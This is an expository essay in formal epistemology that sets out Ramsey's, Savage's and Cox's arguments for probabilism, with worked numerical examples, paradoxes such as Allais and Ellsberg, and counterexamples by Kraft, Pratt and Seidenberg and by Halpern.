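### Credence as a ratio

With values on a scale, we can measure the agent's credence in other propositions, including ones that it cares about. Suppose it is indifferent between a for certain and "b if p, c if not". Ramsey defined its credence in p as

(a − c) / (b − c).

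For example, let b be a rainy outcome worth 100 and c a dry outcome worth 0. If the agent finds this option exactly as good as a sure 60, its credence in rain is 0.6. Rain need not be ethically neutral here, because the value of each outcome already takes the weather into account. If the outcomes were worth 80 and 20 instead, the agent should find the option exactly as good as a sure 56, since (56 − 20) / (80 − 20) is also 0.6. Ramsey had to assume that every choice of outcomes gives the same ratio. He said that the notion of a degree of belief in p is invalid to the extent that this assumption is false.

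Ramsey defined conditional credence in a similar way. Suppose an agent is indifferent between two options that give the same outcome if it stays dry. If it rains, the first option gives a, while the second gives b if it is windy and c if it is not. The agent's credence in wind given rain is again (a − c) / (b − c). Ramsey distinguished this from the credence in wind that the agent would have if it knew it was raining, because that knowledge might, for psychological reasons, change its whole system of beliefs.

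### Proving the laws

The complement rule follows almost immediately. "100 if it rains, 0 if not" is the same option as "0 if there is no rain, 100 otherwise". If the agent values that option at 60, their credence in rain is 0.6 and their credence in no rain is (60 − 100) / (0 − 100) = 0.4.

The product rule states that the credence in "rain and wind" equals the credence in rain times the credence in wind given rain. Let these be 0.6 and 0.5. Ramsey's proof links three options, which with these numbers could be:

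- 30 for certain
- 50 if it rains, 0 if not
- 100 if it rains and is windy, 0 otherwise

The agent's credence is 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in wind given rain. It therefore finds a sure 30 as good as "50 if it rains, 0 if not", and is indifferent to replacing the 50 in that bet with "100 if windy, 0 if not". Indifference is transitive by one of the axioms, so a sure 30 is as good as "100 if it rains and is windy, 0 otherwise". By the definition of credence, the agent's credence in "rain and wind" is 30/100 = 0.3, which is 0.6 × 0.5. More generally, if the agent has credence x in rain and y in wind given rain, a prize of V for rain and wind is worth as much to it as a prize of yV for rain alone, which is worth as much as a sure xyV. Its credence in "rain and wind" is therefore xyV/V = xy.

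Additivity follows from dividing a proposition into two parts. Given rain, the credences in wind and no wind sum to 1, by the same reasoning as for the complement rule. Multiplying each by the credence in rain gives the credences in "rain and wind" and "rain and no wind", so these sum to the credence in rain. If A and B are incompatible, "A or B" can be divided in the same way into the part where A is true, which is just A, and the part where A is false, which is just B. The credences in A and B therefore sum to the credence in "A or B".

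### Choice that depends on presentation

Ramsey's procedure could never assign an agent credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain. Ramsey wrote that if someone's state of mind violated the laws of probability, their choice "would depend on the precise form in which the options were offered", which would be absurd. He mentioned the Dutch book only after this, as a further consequence.

Suppose the rain agent can choose between a sure 55 and a gamble that gives 100 if it rains and 0 if not. If we describe the gamble in terms of rain, the agent values it at 60 and takes it. If we describe it as "0 if there is no rain, 100 otherwise", the agent subtracts its credence of 0.5 in no rain from 1 to get the probability of the 100, so it values the gamble at 50 and refuses it. A bettor could sell it the gamble for 60 under the first description and buy it back for 50 under the second.

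The agent could avoid this reversal by weighting each outcome by its own credence. The gamble would then be worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 60 under either description. But the agent would value "100 if it rains, 100 if not" at 110, which is the same mistake as paying $1.10 for the two tickets. It could instead divide both credences by 1.1 before acting, which would give weights of about 0.55 and 0.45. Its choices would then be consistent, and Ramsey's procedure would assign it a credence of about 0.55 in rain. If belief is a basis of action, then its credence in rain is about 0.55. Someone who thinks there is more to belief will say that the agent is still incoherent and that the procedure fails to detect this.

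Ramsey concluded that the laws of probability are laws of consistency, which extend formal logic to partial belief. He did not think consistency was enough, or even that it was always an advantage, since "it may well be better to be sometimes right than never right". He also thought an intermediate credence could be reasonable for a mathematical statement that nobody has yet proved or refuted. He judged whether a degree of belief is reasonable by whether the habit that produced it is calibrated. For example, a person who always infers that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome should do so with a confidence equal to the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome.

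### Ethically neutral propositions

The construction needs an ethically neutral proposition to start. Ramsey defined neutrality using Wittgenstein's theory that all propositions are built from independent atomic ones. An atomic proposition is neutral if any two possible worlds that differ only in whether it is true are equally good. Most philosophers now reject Wittgenstein's theory. Bradley instead calls P neutral if, for every proposition Q, the agent is indifferent between Q, "P and Q" and "not-P and Q".

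Elliott (2017), in *Ramsey Without Ethical Neutrality*, argues that not even a coin toss meets this condition. Let Q be "either the coin lands heads and I receive $100,000, or it doesn't and I get kicked in the shins". If Q is true, I get the money on heads and the kick on tails, so I care how the coin lands. A similar Q can be built for any proposition that could be either true or false, so none is even close to neutral. We can avoid this problem by considering only the outcomes that Ramsey's options offer, but Elliott finds no good reason to think that neutral propositions exist even then.

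Elliott solves this by using different prizes of equal value. Suppose the agent finds a museum visit on a wet day as good as a picnic on a dry one, and a flat tire on a wet day as bad as sunburn on a dry one. If it is indifferent between "museum if rain, sunburn if dry" and "flat tire if rain, picnic if dry", its credence in rain is ½. The agent can care about the weather itself, because the value of each prize already takes the weather into account. Elliott proves a representation theorem for values on this basis, with further conditions for credences, so Ramsey's method does not need ethical neutrality.

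### The supply of options

Elliott's method needs a large supply of outcomes. For any two outcomes, there must be a proposition with credence ½ and two outcomes that match them in value, one in which the proposition is true and one in which it is false. Ramsey's axioms already require infinitely many outcomes, because they require another outcome halfway in value between any two. He also assumed that for any value there is a world with that value in which p is true, and another in which p is false. Bradley finds this assumption inconsistent with the rest of Ramsey's framework and replaces it with the principle that for any P and Q, some R makes "P and R" exactly as good as Q. For example, however bad rain usually is, we can imagine rainy circumstances that are as good as any prospect you choose.

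No experimenter can offer such options. Ramsey imagined one who had "the power of the Almighty" and could persuade the subject of it. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected that if we convince someone that a coin toss will decide between sun and snow, we change the beliefs we are trying to measure. Ramsey had made the same complaint about bets. Bradley replies that we can ask people what they would prefer if the options were real. That answers Jeffrey's objection, but the method then relies on people's reports of their own preferences. It also works only for agents that understand the question, whereas Bradley remarks that a method based purely on observed choices applies even to earthworms.

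### Expected utility in the definition

The definition of credence assumes that an agent values an option at the average value of its outcomes, weighted by the agent's credences. Ramsey introduced this as a law of psychology. He admitted that the underlying theory of action was false but thought it was still useful, like Newtonian mechanics. *Notes to Frank Ramsey*, a supplement to an encyclopedia entry on him, points out that his definitions presuppose the complement rule and the ratio formula for conditional credence. The definitions therefore assume some of what he set out to prove.

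The assumption also affects what the procedure measures. If someone thinks a long shot has a 1% chance but is so drawn to long shots that "100 if it wins, 0 if not" seems as good as a sure 5, the procedure gives them a credence of 0.05. Ramsey noted that the scale of values already uses expected value for credences of ½, so we may expect the same rule to suit other credences. But a person can value even-chance gambles by expected value and still overvalue long shots.

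Bradley argues that Ramsey's theorem solves the problem of measuring belief but does much less to justify the laws of probability. All measurement presupposes some theory, so a method for measuring belief can assume expected utility theory. But someone who doubts that rational agents maximize expected utility is unlikely to accept Ramsey's axioms as requirements of rationality. Bradley seems right. The point about presentation is a better argument for probabilism than the construction is, because valuing the same gamble differently under two descriptions is odd whatever one thinks of expected utility.

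### How belief depends on the measurement

Ramsey thought a degree of belief had no exact value apart from a way of measuring it. He compared it to the time interval between two events. Einstein showed that the ordinary ways of measuring an interval do not all give the same result, even when done properly, although the discrepancies are too small to matter for many purposes. Ramsey likewise expected different ways of measuring belief to agree only approximately, and less well for some beliefs than for others. So if an experimenter gets 0.6 for rain by one method and 0.5 for no rain by another, the total of 1.1 may come from the difference between the methods rather than a fault in the agent's beliefs.

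In 1929 Ramsey reconsidered the theory in a short note, *Probability and Partial Belief*. The defect of his earlier essay, he wrote, was that it "took partial belief as a psychological phenomenon" for a psychologist to define and measure. Suppes reads this as Ramsey recognizing that he had no serious account of the mechanisms that produce beliefs. According to its archive summary, the note reinterprets subjective probability as a consistency condition on the theory that we act to maximize expected utility. On this reading, anyone who describes an agent as maximizing expected utility has to use weights that obey the probability axioms, whether or not a psychologist could find those weights in the agent's mind. But this doesn't give people a reason to be coherent if they see no reason to maximize expected utility.

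## Savage's argument: probability from axioms on preference

Ramsey measured an agent's values first and used them to work out its beliefs. The statistician Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954, revised 1972), first obtained probabilities from choices about which event to bet a prize on, then constructed a scale of values. He needs no ethically neutral proposition, and he proves that the agent maximizes expected utility rather than assuming it.

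### States, outcomes and acts

A *state* is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant. An *event* is a set of states, which earlier sections called a proposition. An *outcome* is anything that may happen to the agent, and an *act* assigns an outcome to every state.

In Savage's example, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. Breaking the sixth into the bowl gives a six-egg omelet if it is good and no omelet if it is rotten. Breaking it into a saucer first gives a six-egg or a five-egg omelet, with a saucer to wash in either case. Throwing it away gives a five-egg omelet and may waste a good egg. If the cook doesn't know whether one rotten egg spoils an omelet, we can divide each state, good egg or rotten egg, into one where it does and one where it doesn't.

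Savage assumed that the agent has preferences among all such acts, including ones that nobody could offer. In plain words, the postulates on these preferences are:

- P1: Of any two acts, the agent prefers one or is indifferent, and its preferences are transitive.
- P2, the *sure-thing principle*: If two acts have the same outcomes in some states, the preference between them does not depend on what those shared outcomes are.
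- P3: Learning that an event has occurred does not change the agent's preferences among outcomes, unless it had considered the event virtually impossible.
- P4: Which of two events the agent would rather bet on does not depend on the prize.
- P5: The agent prefers some outcome to some other.
- P6, the small-event postulate: If the agent prefers one act to another, we can divide the states into finitely many events, each so unlikely that changing either act's outcome on any one of them would not affect the preference.

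A seventh postulate extends the theory to acts with infinitely many possible outcomes, but the probabilities do not depend on it.

Savage meant the postulates mainly as a way to "police my own decisions for consistency". He defended transitivity partly by introspection. When he noticed that he preferred f to g, g to h, and h to f, he felt the same discomfort as when he noticed that his beliefs contradicted each other, and he always found that one of the three preferences disappeared on reflection.

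The sure-thing principle is easiest to see in a table.

| Act | Rain | Dry and windy | Dry and calm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 |

If the day is dry and calm, A pays the same as B, and C pays the same as D. On any other day, C pays what A pays and D pays what B pays. So an agent that prefers A to B should also prefer C to D.

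### From preferences to an ordering of events

Suppose someone is holding a brown egg and a white egg. We offer them a dollar if the egg they pick is good, and promise to replace both eggs with good ones whatever happens, so that only the dollar depends on their choice. Savage concluded that if they pick the brown egg, they think it is more probable that the brown egg is good than that the white one is. P4 ensures that they would make the same choice for a penny, and P5 ensures that some prize is worth winning.

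These choices order events from least to most likely. P2 makes the ordering additive in the sense that, if Z is incompatible with both X and Y, then X is more likely than Y exactly when "X or Z" is more likely than "Y or Z". In the table, Z is dry calm. Preferring A to B means finding rain more likely than dry wind, and preferring C to D means finding "rain or dry calm" more likely than "dry". An ordering is a *comparative probability* if it is additive in this sense, complete and transitive, and if it ranks the certain event above the impossible event and no event below the impossible event.

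So far we have used no numbers, and our only assumption about the agent's values is that it prefers winning the prize to not winning it.

### From an ordering to numbers

An agent that finds rain more likely than no rain could have a credence in rain of 0.51 or 0.99. We can narrow this down with a lottery of 100 tickets that the agent considers equally likely to win. If it would rather bet on rain than on tickets 1 to 59, but would rather bet on tickets 1 to 61 than on rain, its credence in rain is between 0.59 and 0.61. More tickets give a more precise measurement. If the lottery has n tickets, and the agent considers rain at least as likely as a win for one of k tickets, but not for one of k + 1, then k/n approaches its credence as n grows. In *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability*, Neth compares this to measuring the area of a figure by counting the squares it covers on finer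 and finer grids.

Savage did not want to assume a perfectly fair lottery, and thought P6 easier to accept. If you find X more likely than Y, you can choose a coin, which need not be fair, and toss it so many times that X remains more likely than "Y or this exact sequence of heads and tails" for every possible sequence. Savage proved from P6 that every event can be divided into any number of equally likely parts, and that exactly one probability function agrees with the ordering.

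The agent with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain cannot satisfy these postulates if its bets reflect both numbers. Suppose it considers rain exactly as likely as one of tickets 1 to 60 (a "low ticket") winning, and no rain exactly as likely as one of 50 chosen tickets winning.

1. "Rain" and "low ticket" overlap when it rains and a low ticket wins. Removing the overlap leaves "rain and high ticket" exactly as likely as "no rain and low ticket".
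2. Adding "no rain and high ticket" to both makes "high ticket" exactly as likely as "no rain".

There are 40 high tickets, so no rain is as likely as one of 40 tickets winning. But the agent also finds no rain as likely as one of 50 tickets winning. Unless the agent is indifferent between having 40 tickets and having 50, it has violated transitivity or the sure-thing principle.

Once Savage had derived the probabilities, he could treat each act as a lottery over outcomes and construct a utility scale much as John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had done. According to the summary in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* (Gaifman and Liu, 2017), preferences that satisfy the postulates determine a finitely additive probability function over states and a utility for each outcome, and the agent ranks acts by expected utility.

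### An ordering that fits no probability

P6 can hold only if there are infinitely many states. De Finetti hoped to do without such an assumption, and conjectured in 1949 that any comparative probability on finitely many events agrees with some probability function. Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg refuted this in 1959. Snow (2005), in *Ordinal Subjective Foundations for Finite-domain Probability Agreement*, sets out their counterexample. Exactly one of five cases, a to e, is true, and the agent judges that:

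- "a or c or d" is more likely than "b or e"
- "a or e" is more likely than "c or d"
- "b or c" is more likely than "a or d"
- d is more likely than "a or c"

If a probability function agreed with all four judgments, the probabilities on the left would add up to more than those on the right. But both sides add up to 2P(a) + P(b) + 2P(c) + 2P(d) + P(e), so no probability function agrees with all four. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg nevertheless extended these judgments to a ranking of all 32 propositions about the five cases that is complete, transitive and additive in the sense above.

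Snow uses bets to explain what is wrong with the judgments. Suppose the agent may choose one proposition from each pair and receives $1 for each chosen proposition that is true. It chooses the four on the left and expects to do better than with the four on the right. But the two sets always pay the same amount, which is $2 if a, c or d is true and $1 if b or e is true. Dana Scott showed in 1964 that an ordering on finitely many events agrees with a probability function unless it contains a conflict of this kind. Ruling out all such conflicts takes more than one extra axiom. Conder and Slinko report in *A Counterexample to Fishburn's Conjecture on Finite Linear Qualitative Probability* that Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg gave an infinite set of conditions.

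Savage's postulates exclude the example because adding a fine enough lottery to this ordering would make it intransitive or non-additive. But rationality does not seem to require an agent to have opinions about so many tiny events. Neth treats P6 as a condition for measuring credences precisely, not as a requirement of rationality. This is reasonable, but it leaves a gap in the argument for probabilism, because an agent with the Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg ordering and no opinions about lotteries violates none of the postulates that look like requirements of rationality. To criticize such an agent, we need something like Snow's comparison of the two sets of bets, which again depends on valuing several bets as a package.

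### Allais's choices

The economist Maurice Allais challenged the sure-thing principle with two choices between gambles. Savage presented them as a lottery with 100 tickets:

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, because they would rather have a fortune for certain than risk getting nothing. Many of the same people prefer 4 to 3, because the chances of winning are nearly equal and the prize in 4 is much larger. This violates P2, since the pairs differ only in the last column, where the gambles within each pair pay the same. No utilities fit both preferences either. Preferring 1 to 2 requires

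0.11 × U($500,000) > 0.10 × U($2,500,000) + 0.01 × U($0),

and preferring 4 to 3 requires the opposite.

Savage himself first chose 1 and 4. After arranging the gambles by ticket, he switched from 4 to 3 and regarded this as correcting an error. He compared his mistake to that of a man who is buying a car for $2,134.56 and orders a radio with it because the new total of $2,228.41 seems hardly different. The man then realizes that if he already had the car, he would never spend $93.85 on a radio. Savage accepted that anyone who still held Allais's preferences after careful thought would have to give up or modify the principle. Some philosophers, such as Lara Buchak, defend these preferences as rational. One can argue that the certainty of gamble 1 has value, which we miss when we compare the gambles one column at a time.

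This dispute matters less for probabilism than for expected utility. People with Allais's preferences seem to use the probabilities of the tickets in the ordinary way, but disagree with Savage about how to weigh risks. Neth proves that we can still find their credences, because the theorem needs only preferences among bets with two outcomes, one better than the other. The agent must rank such bets consistently, and must not prefer a bet on a prize to having the prize for certain. Adding the same extra winning event to two bets must not change the agent's preference between them. Along with P4, P5 and P6, these conditions yield a unique probability function.

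The result even covers some plain mistakes. In a study by Birnbaum and Navarrete that Neth cites, most people preferred the second of these lotteries:

- $12 with probability 5%, $14 with 5%, $96 with 90%
- $12 with probability 10%, $90 with 5%, $96 with 85%

The first lottery is better because it gives at least as good a chance as the second of reaching any given amount. But each lottery has three outcomes, so even if a person chooses badly between them, we can still measure their credences with simpler bets.

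### Ellsberg's choices and sets of probabilities

Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example is more damaging. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet $100 on red than on black, but would rather bet it on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow".

With red, black and yellow in place of rain, dry wind and dry calm in the earlier table, these people choose A over B and D over C. They violate P2, as Allais's subjects do, but here the violation affects the ordering of events. If their bets show what they find likely, they find red more likely than black and "red or yellow" less likely than "black or yellow". No probability function agrees with this ordering, and Neth's weaker conditions rule it out too.

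A defender of Savage can reply as before that yellow makes no difference to either choice, so people should revise one of them on reflection. But people have a sensible reason for both choices. The bets they choose have known chances of one third and two thirds, while the chances of the other two could fall anywhere in a wide range.

We can accommodate this by representing an agent's opinion with a set of probability functions. Savage conceded that nobody can determine their own probability for a Democratic president with great accuracy. In a footnote added in 1972, he called such sets "tempting". For the urn, the set could contain every function that gives ⅓ to red and anything from 0 to ⅔ to black. The lowest probability of winning is then ⅓ for a bet on red, 0 for black, ⅓ for "red or yellow" and ⅔ for "black or yellow". An agent that compares bets by their lowest probability of winning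 will make Ellsberg's choices.

Each function in the set obeys the axioms, but the lowest probabilities do not. They are 0 for black, 0 for yellow and ⅔ for "black or yellow". Defenders of these *imprecise credences* therefore reject the standard form of probabilism. They hold that a rational agent need not have a single number when the evidence doesn't determine one.

Comparing bets by their worst case keeps P1 and gives up P2. Cedric Smith's 1961 theory gives up P1 instead. As Vicig and Seidenfeld (2011) explain in *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision*, Smith's agent has a lower and an upper probability for each event. It buys a ticket for less than the lower probability, sells for more than the upper one, and may refuse to trade in between. If the rain agent's 0.6 and 0.5 are upper probabilities, and its lower ones are 0.5 for rain and 0.4 for no rain, a bookie cannot make a Dutch book against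 it. These are the lowest and highest probabilities in the set of all probability functions that give rain a probability between 0.5 and 0.6. So before calling 0.6 and 0.5 incoherent, we need to know whether the agent would both buy and sell at those prices.

De Finetti and Savage objected in 1962 that imprecision costs an agent money. In Vicig and Seidenfeld's retelling of their example in euros, 100 tickets each pay €100 if A is true and are priced at €1, €2 and so on up to €100. Another 100 tickets, at the same prices, each pay €100 if A is false. An agent with credence 0.63 in A buys the 63 cheapest tickets on A and the 37 cheapest against it, and gains €3,581 if A is true and €981 if it is false. An agent with a lower probability of 0.53 and an upper probability of 0.73 buys only 53 tickets on A and 27 against it, and gains €90 less whether or not A is true.

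The €90 comes from ten pairs of tickets that the second agent leaves unsold. For example, the €54 ticket on A and the €37 ticket against it cost €91 together and return €100 whatever happens. An agent with imprecise credences could see this too. It misses the profit only if it judges each ticket alone, and Vicig and Seidenfeld reject that account of how such an agent would choose. The example is therefore better evidence against judging tickets one at a time than against imprecise credences.

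### When outcomes are worth more in some states

An agent that satisfies every postulate may still not have the credences that Savage's theorem gives it. Suppose an agent prefers more money to less in any weather, and is indifferent between getting $100 if it rains and getting $100 if it stays dry. Savage's method gives it a credence of ½ in rain and ½ in dry weather. If $100 is worth 60 units of utility and $0 is worth none, each bet has an expected utility of ½ × 60 = 30.

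But perhaps the agent thinks rain is twice as likely as dry weather and enjoys money half as much on a wet day. Let $100 be worth 45 in the rain and 90 in the dry. The bets are then worth ⅔ × 45 = 30 and ⅓ × 90 = 30. The two descriptions agree on every other act as well. If an act pays x in the rain and y in the dry,

½ × u(x) + ½ × u(y) = ⅔ × ¾u(x) + ⅓ × 1½u(y).

Choices among such acts cannot reveal whether the agent's credences are (½, ½) or (⅔, ⅓). Savage's theorem yields the first pair because it assigns each outcome the same utility in every state. P3 requires only that the agent rank outcomes in the same order in every state, which doesn't guarantee that their utilities are the same.

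Savage considered a similar case, in which someone must choose between a bathing suit and a tennis racket before a picnic. They prefer the bathing suit, but would prefer the racket if they learned that the picnic was not near water. Savage answered that the outcomes are experiences, such as a refreshing swim with friends, rather than owning a bathing suit. The value of such an experience already takes the location into account. Similarly, we could treat "$100 on a wet day" and "$100 on a dry day" as different outcomes. But Savage's theory uses acts that give the same outcome in every state, so the agent would need preferences about getting "$100 on a dry day" when it is raining.

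The preferences in this example fit incoherent credences as well as the two coherent pairs. If the agent's credences are 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain, and $100 is worth 50 units of utility if it rains and 60 if it doesn't, then the two bets are worth 0.6 × 50 = 30 and 0.5 × 60 = 30. A similar equation holds for every other act. An agent can therefore satisfy all of Savage's postulates and still have incoherent credences, so the problem is not limited to measuring belief.

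### From representation to belief

Christensen separates the argument for probabilism into three premises. The first is that rational preferences obey the axioms. The second is that preferences that obey the axioms can be represented as maximizing expected utility under a probability function. The third is that an agent whose preferences can be represented this way actually has the credences given by that function. The theorem establishes only the second premise.

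Lyle Zynda challenged the third without changing the agent's utilities. As Christensen reports, Zynda argued that incoherent credences can fit the same preferences equally well if the agent combines credences with utilities by a different rule. For example, let p be the probability function from Savage's theorem, and suppose the agent's credence in each proposition is p². If p is 0.6 for rain and 0.4 for no rain, the agent's credences are 0.36 and 0.16, which sum to 0.52. If the agent weights the utility of each outcome by the square root of the corresponding credence, it will make the same choices as an agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.4 that maximizes expected utility.

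Patrick Maher answered that probabilities and utilities are "essentially a device for interpreting a person's preferences". On this view, an agent's credences are whatever makes the best sense of its preferences, so if p and u fit those preferences perfectly, nothing more is needed for p to be the agent's credences. Zynda accepted something similar, holding that we may choose p over its rival for practical reasons but should then be less than fully realist about credences. This keeps the probabilistic representation but weakens the norm that credences should obey the probability axioms. If we describe agents with p only for our convenience, it is hard to see why an agent with credences of p² would be irrational.

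Christensen thinks that Maher's test uses too little evidence. Credences explain much besides choices, so the interpretation that fits best overall may not be the one that best fits the agent's preferences. Finding that people with consistent preferences usually have coherent credences would not show that coherence is rational either. If we found that only people with paranoid delusions had consistent preferences, that would not make the delusions rational. Christensen suggests that a weaker premise would be enough for the argument, because probabilism is a claim about ideally rational agents and the link between preference and belief need hold only for them.

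Defining credences by preferences also leaves some agents without credences. Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek give the example of a Zen monk who violates P5 because he is indifferent among all outcomes. Neth restates a related problem, raised by Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg, in terms of advice. If people have credences only when they already maximize expected utility, advising them to maximize it is useless, because those who violate the axioms have no credences to apply the advice to and everyone else already follows it. Neth's own theorem partly avoids this problem, since we can use it to derive people's credences from simple bets and then use those credences to advise them on complicated ones.

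Tying belief to choice still has some merit. The textbook chapter *Probabilism* argues that if a degree of belief were just a feeling of conviction, it would be a mystery why it should obey the axioms or guide action. It compares credence with mass, which is an objective property even though the numbers we use for it depend on a choice of scale. Similarly, Neth suggests that an agent's judgments about which events are more likely are psychologically real, while the numbers only represent them. If so, Zynda's problem seems less serious, because p and p² put all events in the same order. The rain agent's mistake would be in its comparisons with the lottery tickets, and changing the scale would not fix those.

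## Cox's argument: probability from rules for plausible reasoning

De Finetti, Ramsey and Savage all inferred an agent's beliefs from what it would choose. The physicist Richard Cox instead asked, in a 1946 article, how numbers for plausibility must combine to agree with logic. He found that, apart from a choice of scale, they must combine as probabilities do. In *The Algebra of Probable Inference*, Cox (1961) describes the article as deriving the rules of probability from axioms by Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". An argument like this doesn't rely on bets or preferences, so it could apply even to an agent that reasons but has no desires.

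### The assumptions

Cox never gathered his assumptions in one place. Van Horn (2003), in *Constructing a logic of plausible inference*, sets out a careful modern version:

- The plausibility of a proposition, given some information, is a single real number, and more plausible propositions have higher numbers.
- Logically equivalent propositions have the same plausibility, and logical truths have the highest plausibility there is.
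- The plausibility of "not A" is a function S of the plausibility of A. If A becomes more plausible, "not A" does not.
- The plausibility of "A and B" is a function F of two numbers, the plausibility of A given B and the plausibility of B. F is continuous, and raising either number raises the result (unless the other is the value for certain falsehood).

Van Horn needs one more assumption, about which numbers can occur as plausibilities. It comes up below, because the proof fails without it.

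F cannot use only the separate plausibilities of A and B. Suppose heads and tails are equally plausible on a single coin toss. "Heads and heads" is as plausible as heads, while "heads and tails" is impossible, but F would have the same two inputs in both cases and so would give them the same plausibility. The physicist E. T. Jaynes gave a reason for the inputs Cox chose. For "A and B" to be true, B must be true, and then A must be true as well. If B is false, the plausibility of A no longer matters. Van Horn tries every other combination of the plausibilities of A, B, A given B, and B given A. Four candidates survive, and Van Horn admits there is no compelling reason to choose any one of them, but all four use Cox's two inputs, and Cox's is the simplest.

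### The product rule

Let x be the plausibility of thunder given wind and rain, y that of wind given rain, and z that of rain. There are two ways to get the plausibility of all three:

- Combine wind with rain to get F(y, z), then add thunder to get F(x, F(y, z)).
- Combine thunder with wind, given rain, to get F(x, y), then add rain to get F(F(x, y), z).

"Thunder and (wind and rain)" is equivalent to "(thunder and wind) and rain", so the results must agree:

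F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z).

This is the *associativity equation*, and it rules out many ways of combining numbers. Averaging, for example, does not satisfy it. If x, y and z are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, the first route gives the average of 0.8 and 0.3, which is 0.55, and the second gives the average of 0.6 and 0.2, which is 0.4. Multiplication does satisfy the equation, and here it gives 0.064 by either route.

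The mathematician János Aczél proved that if a continuous, strictly increasing F satisfies the equation, then there is an increasing function g for which g(F(x, y)) = g(x) + g(y). If we let w = e^g, the sum becomes a product. Writing w(A) for the rescaled plausibility of A, we get

w(A and B) = w(A given B) × w(B).

So every F that meets Cox's conditions is multiplication on some scale.

Cox's argument works only if F is strictly increasing. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade described a system in which the value of F is the smaller of its two inputs. This F is continuous and associative, but no rescaling turns it into multiplication. If rain has plausibility 0.5, then "rain and wind" has plausibility 0.5 whether the plausibility of wind given rain is 0.6 or 0.9. Many people would find that odd, but Van Horn concedes that some would not.

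Logic also fixes the ends of the scale. Adding a logical truth to A doesn't change A's value, so the top value must be 1. The bottom value must be 0, because if a certain falsehood had the value 0.01, the conjunction of two unrelated propositions with values of 0.05 each would have the value 0.0025 and be less plausible than a certain falsehood.

### The sum rule

"Not not A" is equivalent to A, so S(S(x)) = x. Many functions satisfy this, including 1 − x and (1 − x)/(1 + x). We get a second equation by working out the plausibility of "rain without wind" in two ways. Let y now be the rescaled plausibility of rain, and x that of "rain and wind".

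1. By the product rule, wind given rain has the value x/y. No wind given rain therefore has the value S(x/y), and "rain without wind" has the value y × S(x/y).
2. "Not both rain and wind" has the value S(x). "No rain" has the value S(y) and entails "not both", so its value given "not both" is S(y)/S(x). Rain given "not both" then has the value S(S(y)/S(x)), and multiplying this by S(x) gives the value of "rain without wind".

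Therefore

y × S(x/y) = S(x) × S(S(y)/S(x)).

For y = 0.6 and x = 0.3, the function 1 − x gives 0.3 on both sides. The function (1 − x)/(1 + x) fails because it gives 0.2 on the left and about 0.197 on the right.

The solutions to both equations are S(x) = (1 − x^m)^(1/m), where m is a positive number, so w(A)^m + w(not A)^m = 1. If we define P(A) as w(A)^m, we get the complement rule, P(A) + P(not A) = 1. P also obeys the product rule, because a power of a product is the product of the powers. Finite additivity follows from these two rules, since "A or B" is the negation of "not A and not B".

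### Probability up to a change of scale

Cox's theorem allows plausibilities that are not probabilities, as long as a change of scale turns them into probabilities. For example, Zynda's agent, whose credences are squared probabilities, satisfies Cox's assumptions. It multiplies credences as usual for a conjunction, and if its credence in a statement is x, its credence in the negation is S(x) = (1 − √x)².

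Odds work too, if we let certainty have infinite odds. A probability of 0.6 is the same as odds of 1.5, and the odds of the negation are 1/1.5. The odds of a conjunction are F(x, y) = xy/(1 + x + y), where x is the odds of the first statement and y is the odds of the second given the first. If rain has odds of 1.5 and wind given rain has odds of 1, "rain and wind" has odds of 1.5/3.5, or about 0.43, which correspond to a probability of 0.3.

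Cox wanted principles of this kind. He compared them to Carnot's principle in thermodynamics, which holds on every scale of temperature. But the freedom of scale means that his theorem does not directly condemn an agent with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain. Raising both numbers to the power 1.16 gives about 0.55 and 0.45, which sum to 1. If the agent uses the same scale for everything, it satisfies Cox's assumptions. (Similarly, a probe's raw scores for a sentence and its negation could satisfy them without summing to 1.)

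On that scale, however, each side of a fair coin must have a credence of about 0.55. If the agent instead has credences of 0.5 in heads and 0.5 in tails, no function S fits all its credences, because S would have to assign both 0.6 and 0.5 to the negation of a proposition with credence 0.5. So Cox's argument applies to the agent's credences as a system, and one pair of them is not enough to show that the agent is irrational. To reach probabilism, we also need a reason to put credences on the probability scale. Betting could supply one, since an agent that used squared probabilities as betting prices would be open to a Dutch book.

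### Halpern's counterexample

The derivation of the associativity equation has a gap. It shows that the equation holds for numbers x, y and z if some chain of propositions has those plausibilities, but Aczél's result requires the equation to hold for all numbers in the range. With finitely many propositions, only finitely many triples occur.

Halpern (1999), in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine*, exploited this gap. Exactly one of twelve cases is true, and the cases form four groups of three. Halpern starts from an ordinary probability function, under which the weights within the groups are in the proportions 3:2:6, 5:6:8, 3:8:8 and 3:2:14. In the last group he then moves a tiny amount δ from the first case to the second, but only when the agent's information leaves all three cases of that group open. Each row of the table gives one value of F:

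| Group | First case, given the first two | First two cases, given all three | First case, given all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/5 | 5/11 | 3/11 |
| 2 | 5/11 | 11/19 | 5/19 |
| 3 | 3/11 | 11/19 | 3/19 |
| 4 | 3/5 | 5/19 | (3 − δ)/19 |

Now let x = 3/5, y = 5/11 and z = 11/19. The first and third rows give F(F(x, y), z) = 3/19, while the second and fourth give F(x, F(y, z)) = (3 − δ)/19, so F is not associative. This does not contradict logic, because no single chain of propositions has these three plausibilities. Halpern proves that a smooth, increasing F still fits all the agent's credences, with S(x) = 1 − x, and that no rescaling makes those credences obey the product rule.

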